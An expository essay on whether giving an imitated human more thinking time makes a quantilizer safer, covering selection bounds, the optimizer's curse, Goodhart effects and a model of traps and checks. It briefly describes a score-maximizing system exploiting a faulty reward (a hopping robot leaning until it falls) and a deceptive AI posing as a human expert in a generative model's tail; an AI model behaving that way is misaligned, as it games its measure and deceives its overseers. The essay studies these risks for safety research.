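# Whether More Time to Think Makes an Imitated Human More Cautious or More Radical

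## Imitated humans, thinking time and quantilizers

Human imitation is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe. Designers train a system to predict what a particular trusted person would do, and the system then does that instead of searching for the best way to reach a goal. Some versions give the imagined person far more time to think, so that the system acts as she would after a month, a year or even centuries of thought. The extra time should make her more useful, but it is much less clear whether it would also make her safer. She might catch her mistakes and drop her rasher ideas, or she might arrive at strange, far-reaching plans that nobody in a hurry would think of.

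### Why give the imitated person more time

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it close to impossible to write down by hand an objective that covers everything people care about. A system that notices its own uncertainty can stop and ask a human, and they considered extending this so that the system's whole objective would be to do what a trusted human would have done, "given some time to think about ...". They argued that if the system pursued this objective correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had held the system's abilities herself.

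They credit that argument to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the scheme Christiano describes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a second AI system tries to tell the imitation from the real person, and the imitating system learns to pass as that person. Only the human's own decisions optimize for results in the world, so the scheme's safety depends on what the human would choose. Christiano considers it very unlikely that the human would choose something catastrophic.

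A perfect copy of a person is only as capable as that person, and designers will want more, so they could imitate someone more capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay about systems trained on human text, considers asking such a system to write as an "extremely capable" person, but concedes that this raises the odds of bad outcomes along with the quality of the work. The imagined expert might be a biologist whose excellent invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Nobody has met this expert or has grounds to trust her. Giving the original person more time seems to avoid this problem, since that person keeps the same memories, loyalties and scruples and just gets further with the task. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano lists as an advantage that a hypothetical overseer can think about each decision for longer than would ever be practical in life.

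Christiano does not take it for granted that the imitated human stays the same person. He warns that very long thought might change her priorities, though he wouldn't expect her to drift far in a few hours, which is close enough to ordinary life. The benefit of extra time is also limited. *when to use quantilization*, a forum essay, argues that imitating human reasoning yields speed of thought rather than quality. A person with a century to think takes more steps of the same kind, so she still won't catch an error that she makes every time she checks her work.

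Work after the 2016 agenda has continued the general approach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes having a model predict the most useful outputs humans could produce, such as the results of humans doing AI safety research. It argues that predicting other AI systems would be much more dangerous.

### Imitators and base distributions

An imitator is a learned model that predicts and reproduces what a given human would do. It assigns a probability to each possible action, partly because a person's behavior varies with her mood and with which idea occurs to her first, and partly because the model has limited information about what she would do. The base distribution is the list of possible actions with their probabilities.

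Ignorance is the harder of the two problems to handle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a well-behaved statistical imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give meaningful probability to actions the human would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a remedy for ordinary cases. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of the human, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and defers to the human with the remaining probability. They proved that events unlikely under the human then stay unlikely under the imitator. But a person who has thought for a hundred years is necessarily an unfamiliar situation, and no such person is available for the imitator to defer to.

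### How a quantilizer chooses

An imitator alone gives typical human performance. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer to get better results without searching for the single best action, and MIRI's *New paper* announcement presents it as an alternative to systems that maximize a score. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by their score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q (the selection fraction), and picks from those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

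Suppose the task is to speed up a cure for Parkinson's disease, an example from Taylor et al.'s 2016 agenda, and the imitated person runs a research fund. The plans and figures below are invented. The score measures only how much a plan would help towards a cure, and q is 0.2.

| Plan | Score | Chance the person picks it | Chance the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a contagious virus that carries a protective gene | 90 | 1% | 5% |
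| Rent computers for a broad search through possible remedies | 70 | 9% | 45% |
| Test every approved drug on cells grown from patients | 60 | 10% | 50% |
| Pool the patient records of several hospitals | 50 | 12% | 0 |
| Run a larger trial of the best existing drug | 45 | 15% | 0 |
| Fund three university laboratories | 40 | 15% | 0 |
| Breed a better mouse model of the disease | 30 | 12% | 0 |
| Offer a prize for new ideas | 25 | 8% | 0 |
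| Organize a conference | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Wait for other groups' results | 5 | 8% | 0 |

The top three plans together hold exactly 20% of the probability, so the quantilizer keeps only those and multiplies their probabilities by five. The average score rises from 39 to 66, but the chance of the virus also rises, from 1% to 5%. The virus is a disaster because it could mutate as it spreads, and nobody could call it back. Harm that the score used for selection leaves out, as it does here, is called a plan's hidden cost.

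Taylor's safety result limits how far a quantilizer's expected hidden cost can exceed that of its base distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q. An action in the top fraction gets probability D(a)/q, an action outside it gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between, so Q(a) never exceeds D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of a, and is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of the person imitated if the quantilizer draws from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times if it draws from the top 1%.

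The same reasoning applies to catastrophic actions, meaning those whose harm is very large and cannot be undone. Let p be the total probability that the base distribution gives to these actions. If c(a) is 1 for each of them and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophic action, so a quantilizer takes one with probability at most p/q.

This is a worst case, which the virus plan reaches because it scores so well. Had it scored 20, the quantilizer would never have chosen it. The limit is useless unless p is well below q, which matters because a hard task may need a very small q. It also gives no reason to think that p is small. *When to use quantilization* spells out the usual defence, which is that a person who writes a score may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't forget the ones she often commits herself. That's plausible for the mistakes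 of a normal working day, but it is harder to be confident about plans that she has never considered and would reach only after forty years.

The version about expected cost needs a further condition, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out. The effects missing from the score may make an action much worse than it looks, but there must be a limit to how much better they can make it. Otherwise a huge hidden benefit could offset a huge hidden harm in the person's average, and the quantilizer might keep the harm and discard the benefit. The p/q form doesn't have this problem, because probabilities can't cancel one another.

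Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, each with a deliberately faulty score. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, though its real task was to stay up and cover ground. The system that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizers in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The results are encouraging about avoiding silly exploits of a score, but the experiments didn't test whether quantilizers avoid catastrophe, since the worst a human player could do was lose a game.

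### Thinking time and elapsed time

Thinking time is only the time a person spends reasoning before acting, while elapsed time is the time that passes in the world meanwhile. People who want to make a better decision often wait a month, and they do more than think during that month. They also sleep, calm down, hear news, talk to family, and perhaps find out that the problem has gone away.

The proposals mostly concern thinking time. A long-thinking human, or slowed-down human, is a hypothetical person for whom the world stands still while she thinks for months, years or centuries. Christiano's list in the Arbital essay puts long thought about each decision under one item, and hindsight, powerful computers and assistants under another. A designer could add those too, but without them the long-thinking human can reason about the virus for a hundred years and never run an experiment on it, and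 she has no colleague to tell her that she has started to sound odd.

This makes much everyday wisdom hard to use. "Sleep on it" may be excellent advice for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. If a compulsory waiting period makes people less violent, that could be because they thought through the arguments or because their anger wore off. Only the effect of the arguments would carry over in full to someone for whom time has stopped.

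### What "cautious" and "radical" mean

Calling a plan "radical" can mean at least four things: that it is unusual, has large effects, is harmful, or is irreversible. A plan can have any of these properties without the others. Here "radical" means unusual and large in effect, whether or not the plan does harm. A cautious person chooses fewer actions that risk serious or irreversible harm. On these definitions, long thought could make the same person both more radical and more cautious, if it led her to bold plans that she had checked very well.

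How unusual a plan is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Paying retired perfumers to sniff patients' shirts for an early sign of Parkinson's would be highly unusual, but it is safe and the fund could stop it at any time. Growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory under the standard precautions of the day would seem ordinary to the people planning it, yet the virus could escape through a faulty air filter even if the laboratory followed every rule.

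Large effects aren't inherently bad either, since curing a disease is a large effect. Taylor and colleagues describe how a system that avoids all big impacts could go wrong. If told to build a house, it might build it and then keep the owner from moving in, because living there would change the owner's life.

The distinctions matter for quantilizers in particular because a quantilizer has no test for harm. It protects people only from harmful actions that are rare in its base distribution. An action that the imitated person would hardly ever take has a low probability, which stays low even after dividing by q. There is no such protection against catastrophes caused by conventional actions. If long thought turned a drastic plan from a passing fancy into the person's settled conclusion, the plan would no longer be rare, and the quantilizer would no longer protect against it.

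### Why the rare tail matters more than the average

Most ways of judging whether someone decides well are based on her typical choice. In the table above, the typical choice shows little of the danger. If we removed the virus from the table and gave its 1% to waiting for other groups' results, the average score of the person's plans would fall only from 39 to 38, but her probability of causing a catastrophe would fall from 1% to zero.

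The gap is wider with more realistic numbers. Suppose that thinking for a year improves a person's average plan by half but also raises her probability of catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Someone who inspected a hundred of her choices would have a 99% chance of seeing only better plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could multiply both probabilities of catastrophe by 100, to one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Over a hundred independent decisions at those worst-case rates, the total risk is about 1% if she decides quickly and about 63% if she thinks for a year.

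There is some evidence that the tail of catastrophic behavior is thin for ordinary people. Cohen and Hutter observe in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of anyone. This seems a strong argument about ordinary humans, but it mixes two explanations. Most people would not want to take over the world, and those who did want to couldn't manage it. More thinking time might make people more reluctant, but it also makes them more capable, and we can't tell from the historical record how much of the safety came from reluctance and how much from inability.

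### What different kinds of evidence could show

Theory can identify the conditions under which more thought lowers or raises p, such as how fast a person finds new plans relative to how reliably she checks them, but it cannot supply the rates. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary thinking time alone and assign it at random, which is the cleanest way to learn the direction of its effect, but the experiments run for minutes and the stakes are small. They are also poor at detecting rare outcomes. If researchers watch 3,000 choices and none is catastrophic, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand by the usual 95% standard, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in ten.

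Field experiments on pausing before acting study real harm, such as violence, but they don't separate the effect of thinking time from that of elapsed time. Historical cases include people who thought about one problem for decades and then did something drastic, or decided not to. These cases can prove that an outcome is possible, but they are little help in estimating how common it is, because biographers rarely write about people who think for thirty years and then do nothing. Only philosophical argument covers centuries of thinking, and there are no observations to test it against at that timescale.

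Researchers can put a language model, unlike a person, in the same situation a hundred thousand times, vary how long it reasons, and count how often the outcome is disastrous. The results would describe the model, and researchers would still have to show that the person it imitates behaves the same way.

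## How a change in the human's choices passes through a quantilizer

For a system that only imitates, the safer person to imitate is the one with the lower catastrophe probability p. A quantilizer complicates this because its designer also has to choose the selection fraction q, which must be smaller when the person is worse at the task. If the person almost never finds a workable plan, q must be very small.

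### Comparing p with the chance of success

Let u be the probability that the person picks a plan whose score reaches some threshold for being good enough for the task. The natural choice is q = u, since the quantilizer then draws from exactly the plans that reach the threshold. The limit on its chance of taking a catastrophic action, p/q, becomes p/u. In the Parkinson's example, if a score of 60 is good enough, u is 20% and p is 1%, so the limit is 5%.

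If the same person has more time to think, both p and u may change. The limit falls exactly when p grows by a smaller factor than u. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Thinking time | p | u | Limit (p/u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A year, with a large gain in skill | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A year, with a modest gain in skill | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

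The year of thought raises p a thousandfold, but the change in p alone doesn't determine whether the limit rises or falls. If the year also raises u ten thousandfold, the limit ends up ten times lower than for an hour's thought. If it raises u only a hundredfold, the limit ends up ten times higher.

By the same arithmetic, more caution can raise the limit. Suppose the year makes her so scrupulous that p falls tenfold, to one in ten billion, but she also rejects nearly every plan that would have worked, so u falls a hundredfold. The limit then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Although she is now safer to imitate, a designer who insists on getting the task done has a weaker safety guarantee when quantilizing her.

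A gain in u also disappears if the designer sets a task hard enough to cancel it. If the year-long thinker with the large gain in skill gets a task so difficult that only one in a million of her plans is good enough, then p/u is 1, which is no guarantee. Designers would be tempted to do this, since harder tasks are the reason they want a more capable person.

### When q stays fixed

If the designer uses the same q for both people, the limit depends on p but not on u. At q = 1/100, the limit is one in ten million for the person who thinks for an hour and one in ten thousand for the person who thinks for a year. More thought therefore raises the limit by the same factor as it raises p.

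The hour-long thinker's advantage here is of little use, though, because only one in a million of her plans is good enough. A quantilizer that draws from her best 1% gets a good-enough plan once in ten thousand tries. With the year-long thinker who gained a lot of skill, it gets one every time.

A designer might still have to fix q in advance, because selection uses computing power. A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 1/q plans from the imitator and keep the one with the best score. (This also gives an intuition for the limit. If each draw has a chance p of being catastrophic, the chance that a batch of N draws contains a catastrophic plan is at most N times p.) *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this takes a lot of computing power for a small amount of selection. But if the computing power needed depends on the total thinking time, a person who needs fewer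 draws can take longer over each. A million draws of an hour each come to about 114 years of simulated thought, and a hundred draws of a year each come to 100 years, so the two quantilizers with q = u would need about the same computing power.

All of this assumes that the quantilizer selects once, among finished plans. MIRI reports that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a careless designer could turn a century of thought into a repeated game. Suppose the quantilizer ranked the notes that the person might write each day and threw out only the worst 1%. The worst-case factor for one day is 1/0.99, which is harmless, but over the 36,500 days of a century the factors multiply to a number with 160 digits. No realistic p is small enough to offset that. It's much safer to let her finish thinking and rank only what she would finally do.

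### When the limit is the actual risk

The risk reaches the limit p/q only when every catastrophic plan scores in the top fraction, as the virus plan did. With q = u, the risk is the chance that the person causes a catastrophe given that she picks a good-enough plan. If catastrophic plans score no better and no worse than other plans, the risk stays at p, however small the designer makes q. If all catastrophic plans fail at the task, the risk is zero.

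This makes comparing the two limits less reliable than it looks. Most of a hurried person's disasters are plausibly blunders, such as a mislabelled vial, and a blunder will often spoil the plan's score as well. A disaster still in the plan after a year of checking is more likely to belong to a plan that works, because she would otherwise have dropped the plan. Suppose that only a tenth of the hour-long thinker's p lies in good-enough plans, while all of the year-long thinker's does. The hour-long thinker's actual risk is then 1 in 10,000, the same as that of the year-long thinker with the large gain in skill, whose limit was ten times lower. If long thought changes the kind of disaster in this way, u has to outgrow p by a comfortable margin before the extra time is worth having.

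### When long thought ends in one plan

The examples so far assume that the person's choices stay spread over many plans. Thinking longer might instead lead her to the same conclusion nearly every time.

If she settles on one plan in all but one in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 returns that plan at least 99.99% of the time, even if everything else she might do scores higher. Any q well above one in a million gives a similar result. The quantilizer in effect imitates her, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether that plan is catastrophic.

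Choosing a much smaller q doesn't help. To get past the settled plan, q would have to be around one in a million. When the person's own choice is nearly certain, most of the remaining probability may be on actions that she would never take but the imitator couldn't rule out, so the quantilizer would pick the highest-scoring mistakes in the imitator's model of her.

The problem can arise without centuries of thought. A good enough predictor might be almost certain what an ordinary person would do in the next five minutes, which would leave little spread in a human base distribution. One possible solution is to vary the person's starting state, on the view that people mostly fail to choose a plan because it never occurred to them, and much less often because they considered it and decided it was bad. The imitator could predict what she would do if she saw the options in a different order, felt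 slightly colder, or had just thought of some random words, and the base distribution would include all the results. This can go wrong even in small matters, since changing the temperature is a bad idea if she is deciding whether to wear a jacket, but it seems workable for most everyday choices.

It looks much weaker for a human who thinks for a long time. Over an hour, a random word may well decide which ideas she has. Over a century, she will probably have most of those ideas anyway, and the plans she doesn't choose are more likely to be ones she considered and rejected. If all her starting points lead to the same plan, varying them doesn't restore any spread. If they lead to different plans, the quantilizer again has a range of plans to sample from, but it's a little alarming that a random word could determine what she believes after a hundred years of checking.

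She could also list every plan she would be content with and pick one at random. That would restore the spread in her choices without bringing in plans she had rejected. Every plan on the list would still be subject to her blind spots, the errors she repeats however often she checks.

Narrowing does make the risk easier to find. Rare catastrophic plans hardly ever show up in samples, but if she nearly always picks one plan, the first sample will usually be that plan. A reader may still fail to recognize it as catastrophic, because she has had a century to work out the case for it and the reader may have only an afternoon to evaluate it.

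### Hidden effects in both directions

The comparison of p with u concerns only catastrophes. How bad the quantilizer's results could be on average depends on what the score leaves out. Carey treats an action's true value as its score plus a hidden effect, which may be good or bad. Suppose the hidden effects of the person's actions average no worse than −k, and no single action has a hidden effect better than +c. Then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q.

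The proof starts by subtracting c from every hidden effect, so that none is positive. The person's average is then at worst −(k + c). A quantilizer multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q, so its average is at worst −(k + c)/q. Adding c back gives the result.

The term with c in it measures the loss of hidden benefits, which can be large. For example, a person might have 100 equally likely plans, one with a hidden effect of −99c and the others with +c each. Her average is zero, so she looks harmless. But if the bad plan has the best score, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 picks it every time and loses 99c.

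Carey proved that no method has a better guarantee than quantilizing when hidden benefits have a limit and hidden harms don't. When harms have a limit and benefits don't, either plain imitation or taking the top-scoring action has a better guarantee. When neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything, because any other method could take a hugely harmful action more often than the human does, or a hugely beneficial one less often. Quantilizing is therefore best suited to tasks where the hidden effects are mostly harms.

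This condition probably doesn't hold when plans have both large benefits and large harms. *When to use quantilization* says that limits on either are unrealistic in general, and recommends assuming there are none for a fully general, autonomous task. It leaves open whether narrower tasks might meet the condition. A hurried person running a research fund may come close, since most drug trials don't have large unscored effects. If thinking for a long time makes her radical, she will choose plans with much larger effects, and c will increase even if p stays the same.

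However, a higher u allows a larger q, which shrinks the extra term for lost benefits. That term is 99c at q = 1/100 but only c at q = 1/2. If q = u and u is still small, the term is close to c/u, so thinking longer improves this part of the guarantee on the average result if her chance of success grows by a larger factor than the hidden benefits at stake. Much the same condition applies to the catastrophe probability. People might also notice that a benefit has gone missing, switch the quantilizer off and add the benefit to the score, but they can't do that for benefits they never knew about.

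The p/q limit doesn't depend on c, but the definition of a catastrophic action must include failing to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a virus will escape and spread unless the fund reports a leak, and the person reports it 999 times in 1,000. Reporting the leak does nothing towards a cure for Parkinson's, so a quantilizer with q = 1/100 might keep every plan that skips it and stay silent as often as one time in ten. If silence counts as catastrophic, p is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 10, which matches the risk. A designer who counted only actively harmful plans would put p near zero and miss the danger.

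### Whether quantilizing is worth the trouble

Even where the guarantee holds, quantilizing beats plain imitation only if the person fairly often picks plans that are much better than her average. *when to use quantilization* calls such plans a sweet spot. More thinking time could create a sweet spot by raising u from one in a million to one in a hundred. It could also make one unnecessary, because if nearly all her plans become good enough, the designer can set q close to 1 and accept a risk of about p.

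*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a generative model makes it more powerful only to the extent that it makes it more dangerous. A generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing, already produces samples of what people would do. As q shrinks, the selected samples come from more capable and less likely people, and eventually perhaps from something that isn't a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A reply beneath the essay says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. That seems right, and it leaves quantilizers a modest role in which a high u is valuable.

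A designer can also select hard without noticing. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, points out that a language model given a prompt already behaves like a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written that prompt. Suppose a designer imitates a long-thinking human by prompting a model with the opening words of someone who has thought for a century, and that one human text in ten million begins like that. The prompt alone amounts to q = 1/10,000,000, and deliberately selecting the top 1/100 of the outputs would reduce q to one in a billion. This is a worst case, because a prompt doesn't rank texts by score, but the safety of ordinary human writing would then guarantee almost nothing about the result.

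LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A related method common in practice is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's choices have drifted from those of the model it started as. The penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it restrains the average drift but lets individual actions become far more likely. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 takes it at most once in ten million choices. A system with the same KL divergence from the base distribution could take that action about a quarter of the time.

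*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers scores whose errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. It proves that a system can then reach any score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true performance is no better than the original model's. The paper finds a similar problem with keeping only actions that score above a high threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the original average as the threshold rises. In that case, a quantilizer with a very small q would still respect the p/q limit, but it would take on extra risk for almost no real benefit.

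When errors are light-tailed and, again, independent of true value, harder selection keeps raising the true value of what is selected. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are trained to score text as people would, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they doubt that independence holds in practice, and they warn that future scores may have heavier tails. A designer who can't tell which kind of score she has is better off with a person who succeeds one time in a hundred than with one who succeeds one time in a million, because she can stop selecting long before the largest errors determine the choice.

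## What theory predicts: finding more plans and checking them better

Someone who thinks about a problem for a long time comes up with more plans and checks them more carefully. Having more plans raises her probability of causing a catastrophe, because any of them might look wonderful but be terrible, while careful checking lowers it by giving her more chances to notice the bad ones. Whether thinking longer makes her safer depends on how she divides her time between finding plans and checking them, and on how much each activity benefits from more time.

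*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper about planning in organizations, uses an inequality to separate finding more plans from checking them better. Suppose a planner's estimate of every available plan is within ε of its true expected value, and she picks a plan whose estimate is within δ of her highest. Then she loses at most 2ε + δ compared with the best available plan. The ε counts twice because she may underrate the best plan and also overrate the one she picks. Searching better reduces δ but not ε. In the paper's bound, ε also has to cover plans nobody has tried, so being accurate on average isn't enough.

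### The optimizer's curse

Even a person with no bias tends to overrate the plan she chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose she considers three equally good plans, and her estimate of each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. She picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is probably one she has overrated, and on average it turns out 0.85 worse than she expected. This average shortfall rises to 1.54 with ten plans and 3.85 with 10,000.

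Choosing the plan with the highest estimate usually leads to disappointment even if the plans aren't equally good, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. The highest estimate is at least as high as the best plan's estimate, which is right on average, and the chosen plan can't be better than the best plan. So the highest estimate can't be too low on average, and it will usually be too high. Disappointment shrinks when plans differ in true value, because the best plan's real advantage then often gives it the highest estimate. But it shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected their figures in 2007, and for three plans one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. Disappointment also shrinks if the plans share the same errors. If every plan relies on the same overoptimistic forecast of a laboratory's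 budget, the forecast doesn't favor any of them.

A version of this happens in auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize most. The bidders' mistake is to trust a guess as much after learning it was the highest as they did before. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites groups of six or seven bidders who lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

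Considering only one plan does not protect her if she acts on it only when it looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example involving AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves. Suppose a change does one unit of harm and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The change looks beneficial about one time in six, and when it does, the measurement overrates it by 1.53 units on average.

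This is not very alarming so far, because going from ten plans to 10,000 multiplies the disappointment by only 2.5. If she could judge each plan afresh seven times and average the results, she would be less disappointed with 10,000 plans than with ten plans judged once. She could also correct for the curse as Smith and Winkler recommend, by combining each estimate with what she believed about such plans beforehand and giving less weight to the noisier estimates.

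For example, suppose the true values of plans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She rates a familiar plan at 1, with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange plan at 4, with a typical error of 3. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, she should expect a value of 0.8 from the familiar plan and only 0.4 from the strange one. A human who thought for a long time and made this correction would lean towards familiar plans, which is an argument that careful thought makes people cautious. However, the correction requires her to know how bad she is at judging strange plans. If she thinks her typical error is 0.5 there too, she'll expect 3.2 from the strange plan and choose it.

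### When her own judgment becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Writers on AI safety usually apply it to the score that a designer writes down, but it also applies to a person's own sense of how good a plan is. When she searches through thousands of plans for the one that seems best, she makes that sense a target.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it, two of which matter most here. The mildest is the regressional kind, which includes the optimizer's curse. The top-rated option is worse than it looks but is still the best bet. In the extremal kind, very high values of the measure occur only in unusual circumstances, where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball,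 but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

The fund for Parkinson's research could run into the extremal kind. Among ordinary plans, reaching more patients is a good sign. The plan that reaches the most patients is the contagious virus, because nobody can stop it from spreading. A person who considers ten plans will probably never think of it, so favoring plans that reach more patients works well for her.

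The damage the search does depends on how large her rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when errors follow a normal distribution, but the law may become strong when huge errors are less rare. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors applies to a person's judgment as well as to a written score, and implies that past some point a longer search would gain her nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, with still heavier tails, in which further optimization lowers the true value of what she picks. Errors about the cost of a drug trial are probably mild enough for the law to stay very weak, but errors about things that copy themselves and spread may not be.

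### A model of traps and checks

The optimizer's curse concerns average disappointment, but a quantilizer's safety depends on the chance of catastrophe. A simple model with invented figures shows how search and checking affect that chance. Suppose each plan a person thinks of has a probability r = 0.001 of being an attractive trap, meaning a catastrophic plan that looks better to her than any harmless one. When she checks a trap, she fails to recognize it with probability m. If she misses any traps, she chooses one of them, so the chance of disaster if she considers n plans is 1 − (1 − rm)ⁿ.

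| Person | Plans (n) | Chance of missing a trap (m) | Traps she thinks of, on average | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast human | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Long-thinking human, good checks | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Long-thinking human, excellent checks | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1% |

The long-thinking human with good checks is 50 times better at recognizing traps than the fast human, and yet she is 19 times as likely to cause a disaster. The fast human is fairly safe mainly because she hardly ever thinks of a trap. As long as the risks are small, they are close to r × n × m, so with r fixed the product nm decides who is safer. For the fast human nm is 5. If n grows a thousandfold, m must fall below 0.0005 for long thought to reduce the risk. (For a quantilizer, the chance of finding a good-enough plan matters too, and a longer search would presumably raise it.)

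An m of 0.0005 may not be hard to reach. If each review of a trap has an even chance of exposing it, and the reviews are independent, eleven reviews bring m just below 0.0005. She doesn't have to review all 10,000 plans, because the traps are the ones that look best. She can start from the top, discard about ten traps after an average of two reviews each, and give the first harmless plan all eleven. That comes to roughly 30 reviews, which she could easily do in a year. In this version of the model, the number of plans grows in proportion to the time she spends on search, while m halves with every review, so a sensible human who thinks for a long time should end up much safer than a hurried one.

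### Blind spots

Because the same person does all the reviews, m can't fall below the share of traps she is blind to. If she is blind to one trap in a hundred, m is always at least 0.01, and with 10,000 plans her risk stays at about 9.5% or higher however long she reviews them. Even with m at 0.01, considering more than about 500 plans would make her more dangerous than she was in a hurry.

It's hard to measure how common such errors are in people who think for years, but language models give some idea of how repeated checking can fail. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at 11,015 wrong answers to math problems that eight language models had judged. If the models' mistakes had been independent, few wrong answers would have been accepted by nearly all of them, but a third were accepted by at least six. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised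 the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. So repeated checking can work, but we shouldn't assume it does without testing it on the kind of error that matters.

Good calibration on ordinary cases doesn't rule out a blind spot either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a statistical model is accurate and well calibrated, and its users test it on separate data, but the benefit it predicts for the action it recommends is entirely illusory. The model has hardly any data on cases like that action, so its large error there barely affects its overall accuracy. Similarly, a person who has judged only ordinary research grants could be well calibrated on those and still badly misjudge her first plan to release a virus.

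Some evidence points the other way. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which one person's repeated guesses about obscure quantities had independent errors. Averaging such guesses removes noise, but if they scatter around a wrong belief, averaging won't correct the belief.

The floor can change, because she can spend time improving her judgment. A commenter on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* considers people who have 5,000 years to rate a plan. The commenter would spend the first 4,999 improving themselves and their AI helpers, and would refuse to look at the plan if they still weren't sure they could judge it safely. Someone objects that any judge who isn't perfectly robust still gets fooled. That seems right for a system that searches all possible plans, since some of them would exploit the judge's weaknesses, but it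 is less convincing for a person who judges only her own ideas. However, a person alone in a stopped world has no AI helpers and can't run experiments, and some traps may be impossible to recognize by reasoning alone.

Growing skill may also make her remaining mistakes harder to catch. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs that pass a standard set of tests are more likely to be correct if a stronger language model wrote them. But Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass, which was 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. In terms of the traps, skill lowers r but raises m. Iyengar also found that when the checker gave a score instead of a pass or fail, a stricter passing mark for the stronger model removed the effect, so a thinker who raises her standards as her ideas improve might avoid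 it too.

### Whether the traps win

The model's worst-case assumption is that a missed trap always beats every harmless plan. If traps instead look no better than other plans, considering more plans doesn't change the risk, because traps make up the same share of the plans that survive checking. The chance of disaster is then about rm, or 0.05% for the fast human and 0.001% for the long-thinking human with good checks. In this case, any improvement in checking makes her safer, however many plans she considers.

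The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a long search also finds gems, which are plans that look as spectacular as the traps and really are that good. If gems are as common as traps, at one plan in a thousand, and the human picks at random among the gems and missed traps she has found, her risk is given by a formula that Iyengar derived for language models. The formula multiplies the chance that she finds at least one gem or missed trap by the share of these plans that are traps. The fast human's risk is still about 0.5%, but the long-thinking human's risk with good checks falls from 9.5% to about 1%. More searching would hardly increase it, and m would only have to fall to about 0.005 for it to match the fast human's risk.

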